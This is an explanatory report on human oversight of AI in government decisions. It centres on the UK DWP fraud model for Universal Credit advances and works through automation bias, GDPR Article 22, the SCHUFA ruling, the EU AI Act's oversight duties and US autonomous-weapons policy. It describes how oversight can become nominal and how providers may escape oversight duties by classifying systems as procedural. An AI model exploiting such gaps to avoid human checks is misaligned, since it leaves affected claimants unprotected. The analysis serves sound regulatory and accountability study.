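# Human oversight of AI in high-stakes domains: who exercises it and whether it reaches routine government decisions

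## What human oversight is and who can exercise it

Human oversight of AI is the arrangement by which people monitor an AI system, correct its output and can stop it. Governments ask for it where a wrong output could harm someone's health, liberty or income. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires people to oversee the systems it classes as high-risk. Who oversees a system and what that person can change vary a good deal, as an ordinary benefit claim shows.

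### A flag on a benefit claim

Suppose an AI system flags a claim at a benefits office for possible fraud by the applicant. A caseworker, who handles and decides individual cases, must choose whether to stop the payment.

The UK has a very similar system. People who claim Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to cover their bills until their first regular payment arrives. Since around 2022, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has screened these requests with a machine-learning model trained on past fraudulent ones. According to DWP's December 2025 transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model uses data from the live claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. If the risk is high, a DWP employee reviews all the relevant information and approves or declines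 the request before any money is paid. A claimant who is refused can appeal in the ordinary way or ask again.

DWP automatically approves requests that none of its fraud controls flag, without involving a caseworker. Its statement that "there is always a human intervention and decision" therefore applies only to flagged requests. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, and it withholds the figures on how often it uses the model.

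Unlike the caseworker in the textbook case, who cuts off a running claim, the caseworker in the real one holds back a first payment. That may change. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* describes a trial in which a model helps to choose existing claims for review, again with staff making every decision. Not every flag comes from AI. DWP has begun asking banks to check accounts against eligibility rules, and its announcement, *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, cautions that a flag, which is a reason to look at a file, "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing".

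The caseworker may not properly check the machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A caseworker with this bias may see the payslip that clears the claimant and discount it, or may never read far enough into the file to find it. Researchers have found the bias in senior radiologists too, so inexperience alone doesn't explain it. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which polices the EU institutions' own use of personal data, concludes that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signs it.

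DWP responds by hiding the model's role from the employee, who sees no risk score and isn't told that a model made the referral. It also mixes in a control group of other requests. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, by the campaign group Foxglove, reports a similar blend of high- and low-score cases and concludes that the algorithm does not influence the outcome of the caseworker's review. The algorithm still affects who gets a review, and a caseworker cannot refuse a request that nobody reviews.

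Hiding the score is a strong defence against automation bias, but an employee who doesn't know that a model is involved can't oversee it. The EDPS defines human oversight as monitoring a system's operations, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene, and this employee can do none of these. They may decide the claim more fairly than they would with a score on the screen, but someone else has to notice if the model keeps sending them the wrong people.

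### The people who might be called the overseer

At least seven parties, including the caseworker, could exercise this oversight. The table shows what each can usually see and change in a benefits system of this kind.

| Who | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, inputs, error rates across many claims | The model, its risk threshold, what appears on the caseworker's screen |
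| Procurement official | Bids, the supplier's test results, the draft contract | Contract terms before purchase, such as access to logs or a way to override |
| Agency head | Totals for referrals, savings and differences between groups | Targets, staffing, whether the agency keeps the model |
| Caseworker | One claimant's file, sometimes with a score | The decision on that claim |
| Appeal officer | The same file, plus whatever the claimant adds | That decision, once the claimant has challenged it |
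| Regulator | What the agency discloses or the law lets the regulator inspect | The agency's practice, by advice or by order, depending on its powers |
| Court | The evidence that the parties bring | The decision under challenge, and sometimes the lawfulness of the whole scheme |

Only the caseworker, the appeal officer and the court deal with a named claimant, and the last two become involved only after the decision. The people who can change the model see claimants in aggregate. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight along similar lines: real-time overseers correct single outputs, systemic overseers watch for patterns and retrain or redesign the system, and compliance overseers enforce the rules. The scheme depends on people in each layer telling the others what they notice. At DWP, the caseworker sees nothing about the model to report, so managers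 must learn about its mistakes from the statistics.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment published in July, compares how often the model flagged people in different groups with how often caseworkers then refused them. The model was more likely to flag non-UK nationals than UK nationals, but caseworkers were no more likely to refuse them once flagged. It flagged some age groups more often, but a smaller share of those flags were correct, and the department conceded that the model was not working as well as expected for those groups. Age was the only legally protected characteristic the department could test, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its equality questions. The department decided to keep the model and retrain it, which may help next year's claimants but does not help anyone the old version flagged by mistake.

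DWP counts a flag as correct when the caseworker refuses the payment, and the model learns from the outcomes of past requests. If caseworkers are consistently wrong in some way, the model will tend to learn the error, and the error will count as a success on the scorecard. The department's finding that the model is about three times better than random selection at spotting fraud risk depends on the same human decisions.

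Outsiders depend on what the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) discloses. Public Law Project, a legal charity, believes that a July 2022 National Audit Office report was the first confirmation that DWP used machine learning to detect Universal Credit fraud. The department had turned down many earlier information requests, according to Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*.

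The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which watches over the rights of EU citizens living in the UK after Brexit, gained more access. It asked whether the model disadvantages some nationalities, visited the department and discussed classified material. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the IMA was satisfied that nationality is not a risk factor in the model and took no further action. But a model can flag foreign nationals more often even if nationality is not one of its inputs, and DWP's own assessment had measured such a gap. The IMA discussed that assessment with the department, though because the evidence is classified, nobody outside can check how much weight it gave the gap.

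Members of Parliament have had less success in getting answers. In October 2026 one of them asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion DWP had upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. DWP replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This can be reconciled with the transparency record, because the Advances model refers requests to an employee for a check, not to fraud investigators. But the reply didn't mention the model or give any of the figures requested.

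### In, on and over the loop

Engineers and lawyers often describe a person overseeing a system as in, on or over the loop. A human in the loop approves each decision. A human on the loop lets the system run by itself but monitors it and can intervene. A human over the loop sets the system's aims and limits and reviews its overall results.

People use the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them more precisely by what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop if no decision can be issued without them, and on the loop if the decision is issued anyway and they have to act to intervene.

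Two hypothetical benefits offices use the same model and have equally overworked staff. In the first, a payment stops only if a caseworker signs. In the second, it stops after two days unless a caseworker objects. If nobody gets to the file that week, the claimant keeps the money in the first office and loses it in the second. Baum and Laux argue that the caseworker's role differs in kind between the two designs, and I think the example supports them. A well-known scale of automation levels places the designs one step apart, as though the second were only slightly more automated.

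DWP pays an advance on a flagged request only if a caseworker approves it, so human review doesn't automatically favour the claimant. The department says people whose flagged requests are approved typically wait one extra day.

Baum and Laux do not use the term "over the loop", but two of their varieties of on-the-loop control come closest to it. In the first, someone periodically checks logs or totals and adjusts the system afterwards, as in the fairness assessment. In the second, someone sets limits in advance that can later be revised. Neither can help an individual claimant, because both act on how future decisions will be made.

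More controversially, Baum and Laux hold that oversight proper is always corrective. They treat someone whose approval the process needs as part of the process, so an official who clicks "approve" all day without thinking is in the loop but oversees nothing. A trained monitor with real power to intervene might protect people better. But they acknowledge that monitors must stay attentive while having little to do, which people are bad at. In a small office, the approver may also have to be the monitor, and would then be checking a process they are busy running. Baum and Laux propose adding a second, independent overseer higher up.

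### Oversight during a decision and review after it

All of this concerns what people can do before a decision bites. Human review is a narrower thing: a person looks again at a decision already made, usually because the affected person asks. The dividing line is whether anyone can step in before the output takes effect, however long that takes. If an official checks a day's decisions in a batch and only then releases them, that is still oversight during the decision. (DWP's transparency record describes the caseworker's check under the heading "Human review", although it happens before payment.)

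Review lets the claimant speak, but it starts only if the claimant manages to request it. For Universal Credit, the first stage is a "mandatory reconsideration", in which DWP looks at its own decision again. The charity Child Poverty Action Group complains in *Fixing universal credit for families* (2026) that claimants' online accounts have no dedicated function for requesting one, and that people can lose money they are entitled to through the resulting confusion, delay and "gatekeeping". It also wants DWP to face time limits. A correct decision after two months is little help to someone who needed an advance to pay this week's rent.

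An agency can also check a sample of finished decisions without waiting for complaints. EDPS accepts that this may be the only practical option where volumes are high, but points out that harm may already have occurred by the time anyone looks, and that an error in a case outside the sample may never be noticed.

### When the named overseer has no effect

A rule can name an overseer without giving that person any ability to affect individual cases. Responsibility is easy to assign in writing. DWP's *Artificial intelligence security policy*, for example, makes staff accountable for how they use AI tools. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so, and so create an illusion of control.

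People can have formal authority to oversee a system but lack the means or incentive to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but according to EDPS they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management set targets for volume, which gave them a reason not to intervene.

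Lawmakers and courts have tried to say when involvement is meaningful, broadly when the person has the authority, knowledge, information and time to change the outcome. How often that holds in routine administrative decisions, the benefit claims, fraud checks and permits that agencies decide in volume, is a factual matter. Six kinds of evidence bear on it:

- Legal texts show whom the law makes responsible and what powers it gives them, whether or not anyone uses those powers.
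- The mandates of oversight bodies, meaning the regulators, boards and inspectors that supervise agencies without deciding individual cases, show which systems somebody has the job of watching.
- Inventories and audits can show which systems agencies admit to using, and whether the safeguards they claim exist.
- In an experiment the researcher knows the right answer, so the results can show whether people catch a wrong output, at least under test conditions.
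- Records of systems in use can show the override rate, the share of outputs that overseers reject or change, although a low rate may reflect either a good model or inattentive staff.
- Public inquiries and court cases can show in detail how oversight worked or broke down inside one scheme, usually one that had gone badly enough for somebody to investigate or sue.

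## What the law means by meaningful human involvement

Two European laws apply when a caseworker reviews a claim that an AI system has flagged. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that no person really makes. The AI Act regulates the system and the people who supervise it, and requires that someone be able to correct the system. An office can therefore comply with one law and break the other.

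### Decisions that nobody really makes

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping a benefit payment plainly has such an effect. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that such a decision is otherwise unlawful, whether or not the person objects.

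Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an agency can't avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions just by having somebody sign each one. Whoever checks the decision must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider all the relevant data. If an official routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence over it, the decision is still solely automated.

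Officials can have authority without competence, or the reverse. A trainee may have the power to dismiss a fraud flag but not understand a self-employed claimant's accounts. An experienced adviser may see that the system is wrong but have a manager who forbids overrides, as happened in some Polish job centres.

For public agencies, the exception for decisions authorised by law matters most. A national parliament can let a benefits office stop payments without a caseworker, and the GDPR's preamble mentions fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as a possible use. Article 22 expressly guarantees human intervention only for decisions based on contract or consent, but the CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must also let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the result. Under such a law, a claimant is entitled to human review after the payment stops,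 but nobody has to look at the file beforehand.

### When a score counts as the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is usually known as the SCHUFA case, after a German company that sells lenders scores estimating how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

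The CJEU had to decide whether producing the score was already an automated decision. It split Article 22 into three conditions. First, there must be a decision, a term the Court read broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Second, the decision must be solely automated, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's computers produced the score. Third, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the German court had found that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low. Because the score played a "determining role", the Court held that producing it was itself a decision under Article 22.

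The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA could describe its score as preparatory and owe the applicant no explanation. The bank couldn't explain the score either, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA arrived at it.

The CJEU did not set a threshold for how heavily someone must rely on a score before it becomes the decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the CJEU took the banks' heavy reliance from the German court's description rather than measuring it. If a lender departs from the score in one case out of five, the score might or might not count as the decision.

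Another difference from a bank is that a benefits office often runs the model itself. It can then explain both the score and the decision, which closes much of the gap. The two cases are more alike if an outside supplier scores the claimants and the office stops paying nearly everyone who is flagged. The argument that the flag was the decision looks weak if caseworkers clear half of the flagged claimants after reading their files.

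In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier read the judgment more broadly, to mean that a decision can be automated even when the responsible person has full formal and substantive power to decide otherwise. This goes a little beyond the judgment, because the Court didn't examine what any bank employee was free to do. But it fits the Court's interest in what happens to applicants in practice, and it would cover a caseworker who could override every flag but never does.

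### The UK's replacement for Article 22

The UK kept Article 22 in its domestic law after Brexit, and Parliament then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR put the regulators' idea into statute by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling. Profiling is the automated evaluation of things like a person's reliability or economic situation, and it includes giving a claimant a fraud score.

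The UK definition is firmer than the old wording, but the consequences are milder when a decision doesn't meet it. In the EU, a solely automated decision with significant effects is unlawful unless an exception applies. In the UK, it is generally lawful if the organisation tells the person about it and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK keeps the tighter restrictions mainly for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records, so they could matter a good deal in disability benefits and much less in bank balance checks.

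A UK benefits office whose caseworkers rubber-stamp the flags may therefore be acting lawfully, provided it has a legal basis for the decisions and offers those safeguards. If it insists that its caseworkers make the decisions, it avoids the safeguards, and any dispute will be about whether their involvement is meaningful. DWP's automatic approval of unflagged advances is solely automated on any reading, but few people will challenge a decision to pay them. The Act also lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, issues guidance on the rest.

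### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires of the system

Baum and Laux observe that lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a person in the loop. They read Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring someone outside the process who can correct it. In one of the previous section's two hypothetical offices, a payment stops after two days unless a caseworker objects. Every claim that nobody opens there ends in a solely automated decision, which the GDPR restricts. The same design could satisfy Article 14, because the caseworker can block the decision.

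Article 14 is mainly addressed to the provider, the organisation that develops a high-risk system or puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. It can build safeguards into the product or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists five things the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

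- Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies. A caseworker would need to know, say, that the model does badly with irregular earnings. To notice that flags had doubled since last week, somebody would need totals.
- Remain aware of automation bias. The provider could put a warning next to the score or supply training material, and the Act doesn't say how much is enough.
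- Interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows 87, the caseworker has to know whether that is an 87% chance of fraud or a rank among this week's claims.
- Disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system in a particular case. Here the caseworker pays the claimant despite the flag.
- Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state. In a benefits office, a safe state is presumably one in which people keep getting paid, but the Act doesn't spell this out.

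The article does not seem to require one person to have all five capabilities. An office could let caseworkers override individual flags and give a technical manager responsibility for monitoring and the stop button, which few offices would give to a junior official.

The Act specifies a number of overseers only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, and not, for example, for systems that flag possible fraud. The deployer of a biometric system of this kind may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

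A provider can meet most of Article 14 with a well-designed screen and a working override button, but whether anyone has time to use the button depends on the deployer.

### What Articles 26 and 27 require of the office

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them "the necessary support". This list does not include time, and neither does Article 14. A court could well decide that support includes enough time to read the file. Until one does, an office that allows two minutes per claim breaks no express rule, and the article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

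Organisations may be tempted to treat the duty as paperwork. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that point to an organisational chart as evidence of oversight and assume it is enough. A chart showing that somebody holds the job doesn't prove that the person has had any training or that managers tolerate overrides.

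Some of the deployer's other duties would make weak oversight easier to detect. A benefits office would have to keep the system's logs for at least six months where it controls them, and an inspector could compare them with the time caseworkers spent on each flag. The office would also have to tell claimants that a high-risk system was helping to decide their cases, which they need to know, at a minimum, before asking for a review. If the office had reason to think the system posed a risk to people's rights, it would have to suspend the system's use and notify the provider and the supervising authority.

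Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems of this kind. The assessment covers how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it will affect and the specific risks, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. It also covers the oversight measures and what the deployer will do if a risk materialises. A benefits office that did this honestly would have to compare the expected number of flags per week with the number of caseworkers. But an office can meet the requirement to describe its oversight measures even if those measures have never caught a mistake.

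### Which office tools escape these duties

Articles 14, 26 and 27 apply only to high-risk systems. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that these make up 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market. Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses that can make a system high-risk, including education, border control and public benefits. *Essential Services Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that the benefits entry covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential assistance. The entry also covers AI used to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. A fraud flag that leads to a stopped payment is probably covered, though an office might argue that its model only picks which files to check.

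Article 6(3) takes some listed systems out again. A system is exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", in the wording that Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, reproduces. (The US federal category of high-impact AI turns on a similar idea, whether the output is a principal basis for the decision.) The system must also meet one of four conditions, which activeMind.legal sets out:

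- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a task preparatory to an assessment.

A lot of office software fits this description. The law firm Freshfields gives classifying documents and turning unstructured data into structured data as examples of narrow procedural tasks. In a benefits office, such a tool might sort the post or copy the earnings figure from a payslip into the claim. Suppose it misreads a monthly figure as a weekly one, and the caseworker sees an income far above the limit and stops the payment. If the provider has classified the tool as procedural, Article 14 did not require anyone to design it for human oversight.

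The exemption in Article 6(3) doesn't cover fraud scores. Under the final part of that article, a system listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people, and estimating how likely a named claimant is to be cheating is profiling. In a benefits office, the exemption mostly applies to the clerical software used alongside the score.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, although they have to document the assessment and register the system. Laux and Ruschemeier object that no authority checks the claim before the product goes on sale. They also argue that automation bias undermines the reasoning behind the exemption, because people can end up following a tool that its provider sees as mere support. Once the system is exempt, the duty to make overseers aware of that bias no longer applies either. They propose letting providers claim the exemption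 only after checking the system against that duty, but leave open whether this would be enough.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a supplier can't avoid the high-risk category by promising that a caseworker will always take the final decision. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, summarises the draft as saying that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for and so doesn't affect its status. The Act requires oversight of high-risk systems, so oversight can't also exempt them. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a post on the legal blog Data Protection Report, quotes the draft as ruling out an exemption gained "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The kind of involvement may still help to show that a task is procedural or preparatory. The draft also treats linked systems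 as one if their joint output materially influences a decision, which should stop a supplier from splitting a scoring system into parts that look harmless separately.

These guidelines don't appear to be final. They were due by 2 February 2026, but the Commission was consulting on a draft until 23 June, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *High-risk AI system guidance published* (2026). In September the Commission still described them as a draft on its website, in *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. A final version won't be binding, because only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

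The high-risk duties don't apply yet either. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission says public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply for systems already in use before those dates, unless a significant design change makes the duties apply sooner. If one of these older systems flags someone in 2029 and its design hasn't changed significantly, that person may have only the GDPR to rely on.

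### Six considerations from the privacy regulators

The fullest official account of what makes oversight meaningful is the *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems*, which has no legal force. The Global Privacy Assembly, a forum of data protection authorities from around the world, adopted it in September 2025. Canada's privacy commissioner drew it up with 13 co-sponsors, and the US Federal Trade Commission abstained. The resolution lists six considerations, "some or all" of which may affect whether oversight is meaningful.

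The overseer first needs agency, which means having real control and being able to use it without fear of repercussions. Clarity of role means knowing whether the job is to assess a decision the machine has made, to accept or reject a recommendation, or to treat the output as one input among many. Caseworkers who treat a flag as a finding of fraud have misunderstood their role. The overseer also needs to know the benefit rules and the system's weak points.

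Resources include sufficient time and a reasonable workload, which the AI Act's text doesn't mention. They also include information about the training data and the system's logic, colleagues to consult and, in some cases, a way to ask the claimant questions. A short phone call may explain an odd-looking bank transfer when the file can't. On timing, the Assembly considers oversight unlikely to be meaningful if the person affected can get help only after feeling the effects of the decision. Under the sixth heading, evaluation, organisations should judge overseers on whether they checked diligently, not on how the decisions turned out. Managers in Australia's Robodebt scheme did nearly the opposite by setting volume targets.

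Like the EDPS, the Global Privacy Assembly accepts sample checks where volumes are high. It recommends that overseers record why they reject an output, and that organisations plant wrong decisions to see whether anyone catches them. It also warns that oversight can't fix a fundamentally flawed system. An office whose model is mostly wrong should withdraw the model before hiring more people to correct its outputs.

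### The tests applied to one benefits office

The table applies the tests to three versions of the same office. In the first, a caseworker must sign before a payment stops but has two minutes per file. In the second, the payment stops unless a caseworker objects in time. In the third, the caseworker reads the whole file without knowing that a model picked it, much as happens at DWP. The verdicts are interpretations of the texts, and no court has ruled on these facts.

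| Test | What it turns on | Two-minute sign-off | Stops unless someone objects | Caseworker unaware of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Whether someone with authority and competence weighed all the data | Probably fails | Fails for every file nobody opens | Probably passes |
| SCHUFA | How heavily the outcome depends on the score | The flag may be the decision if nearly all flags end in a stopped payment | The flag is the decision by default | Hard to show reliance on a score the caseworker never sees |
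| UK Act of 2025 | Whether human involvement was meaningful, given the role of profiling | Probably solely automated, so safeguards apply | Solely automated for unopened files | Probably meaningful |
| AI Act Article 14 | Whether the system enables people to understand, override and stop it | Can pass | Can pass | Passes only if somebody else can oversee the model |
| AI Act Article 26 | Whether the office assigned competent, trained people with authority and support | Doubtful if support includes time | Depends on staffing | Fails unless the office assigns somebody else |
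| AI Act Article 27 | Whether the office assessed the risks and described its oversight beforehand | Can pass on paper | Can pass on paper | Must describe who oversees the model |
| Global Privacy Assembly | Six considerations, none of them binding | Weak on resources | Weak on timing | Weak on clarity of role and on information |

The Article 6(3) exemption has no row because a model that scores individual claimants can't use it.

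The tests differ most when the caseworker doesn't know about the model. That caseworker seems to count as a real decision-maker under the GDPR and the UK Act, but can't be the overseer under the AI Act. An EU agency that copied DWP's design would therefore need a second person to watch the model, with the power to stop it.

### Whose job is it to prevent automation bias?

The AI Act is apparently the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier think this makes the wrong party responsible for dealing with the bias, or at least only one of the right ones. Psychologists trace the bias to many causes, including tiredness, workload, the difficulty of the task, training, the social environment and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The provider controls the interface and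 the instructions, but most of the other factors are up to the benefits office.

They offer a partial answer. Article 26 requires deployers to ensure that overseers have competence, training and support. It doesn't mention automation bias, but they consider it possible and plausible to read the article in light of Article 14, so that the training must cover that bias. This reading would make the office responsible for the causes of automation bias that it controls.

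Another possible reply is that the Act lets a provider specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and the deployer must follow the instructions for use. The instructions could therefore cap each caseworker's reviews at, say, forty flags a day, and the office would arguably have to comply. But a provider has little reason to add a limit that makes its product more expensive to run, and an office could cite its freedom to organise its own resources. On balance the objection still holds, because the Act allows a provider to address workload but doesn't clearly require anyone to.

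Laux and Ruschemeier also expect some providers to treat the duty as a notice requirement that a line of on-screen text would satisfy. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. A provider might also go too far the other way and design the system to display warnings about its own output so that overseers reject more of it. Excessive doubt about a fraud flag mostly helps the claimant, but excessive doubt about a recommendation to approve a claim can cost an eligible person their money.

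Enforcement is harder still because awareness is a state of mind. One bad decision rarely proves bias, since a caseworker may have misread the file for some other reason. Re-running the office's work as an experiment would usually be too slow and expensive for a court case. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the realistic option is expert testimony from psychologists who examine the working conditions and the time stamps on decisions.

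Even an expert overseer needs to know what the right decision would have been, and people sometimes disagree about that. The article gives the example of a hiring system whose maker promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the best-performing group's. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. This is unfair by the maker's own standard, but an overseer might reasonably think a difference of one candidate is too small to show unfairness, and EU discrimination law doesn't depend on the maker's threshold. An overseer who let the result stand may have been biased or may simply have disagreed that it was unfair.

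The paper proposes that the technical standards accompanying the Act refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, for deployers as well as providers. Such a clause could keep pace with new findings without an amendment to the Act. But it would also tie a legal duty to a field in which, as the paper acknowledges, the causes and remedies are still uncertain.

### What the legal texts cannot show

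*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes a range of ways a regulator could check compliance, from simple checklists to costly empirical studies of whether oversight works. With a checklist, an inspector would ask whether the benefits office has named an overseer, trained that person and provided an override button. The office could answer yes to all three questions even if nobody there had overridden a flag for a year.

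The wording of a statute does not show how many minutes caseworkers spend on a file, what managers say to caseworkers who override a flag, or whether a wrongly flagged claimant got the money in time to pay the rent. It also does not show how many suppliers will avoid the oversight duties altogether by classifying their products as procedural or preparatory.

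## Who answers for AI in national security

The AI Act's oversight duties do not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company uses them (Article 2(3)). Other uses of the same system are not excluded, so if police borrow an intelligence service's face-matching tool to look for burglars, the Act applies to that use.

The US has a comparable gap. The federal government's general AI rules, set out in Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum M-25-21, don't cover national security systems and exempt intelligence agencies from some requirements. Federal law defines national security systems by function, such as intelligence work, the command of forces or the control of weapons, so the general rules don't apply to software that helps to pick a target. The definition leaves out routine administrative software such as payroll,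 so the rules can apply to that software even when the military uses it.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense has its own rule for weapons. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets an operator has selected. Designers must build both so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

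The glossary defines "failure", "operator" and "target selection", but not "appropriate" or "human judgment". CNAS (2023), a defence think tank, notes that the phrase is unchanged from the earlier version and that American diplomats have long relied on it in talks at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the phrase open, because no single level of judgment would suit both a ship's crew that may have seconds to stop an incoming missile and a planner who may have days to choose which bridge to bomb. But the directive sets no minimum, so an outsider can't say what would breach it.

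CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrects an army colonel who said in 2021 that a person had to be in the decision cycle to authorise each engagement. The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons contains no such requirement. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, by deciding to release a weapon in a certain area for a certain time. The weapon must then finish within the limits that the commander and operator intended, or else stop or request more input. This is closer to being "over the loop", where a person sets the limits, than "in the loop", where a person approves each strike.

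### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before operational use, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A weapon that has changed substantially since its approval, for example because it is now meant for different targets, needs both approvals again.

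At the first stage, the officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for the risk to people and things that aren't targets. They also look for a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. At the second stage, they require evidence that the controls and training worked in demonstrations, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it doesn't work as intended, and that somebody is monitoring for changes in the conditions of use.

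Several weapons skip this process:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously.
- Weapons that defend bases, ships or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects.
- Supervised weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, again only against objects.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some forms of jamming.

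In an urgent case, any of the four senior officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. The directive also doesn't apply to cyber operations, mines or systems that aren't weapons. It probably wouldn't cover a program on a headquarters computer that only suggests targets to an analyst, even though the suggestion might determine who gets killed.

Much depends on how the department classifies a weapon. A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator selects the particular formation of tanks it attacks, but autonomous if the operator tells it to find any tank of a given model, even though the hardware might be identical. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* observes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. Providers have similar latitude in classifying their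 systems under the AI Act's exemption for procedural tools.

It isn't clear how often anyone has used the approval process. Shortly before the 2023 revision, when the rule was about ten years old, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz confirmed to FedScoop that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review (*Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*). Later in 2023, the department declined to discuss its reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

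### Commander, operator and reviewer

Suppose an operator launches an autonomous drone to hunt missile launchers in a marked area for an hour, and it destroys a farmer's water truck. The operator answers for the launch, and must have used the drone as trained, with appropriate care, and within the law of war and the rules of engagement. If they launched despite a fault showing on the screen, they are responsible for the mistake.

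The commander answers for choosing that weapon for that mission. Under the directive, commanders must use a weapon consistently with its design, testing and approval. If the Pentagon approved the drone for open desert and the commander sent it over farmland, even a careful operator couldn't have corrected the commander's mistake.

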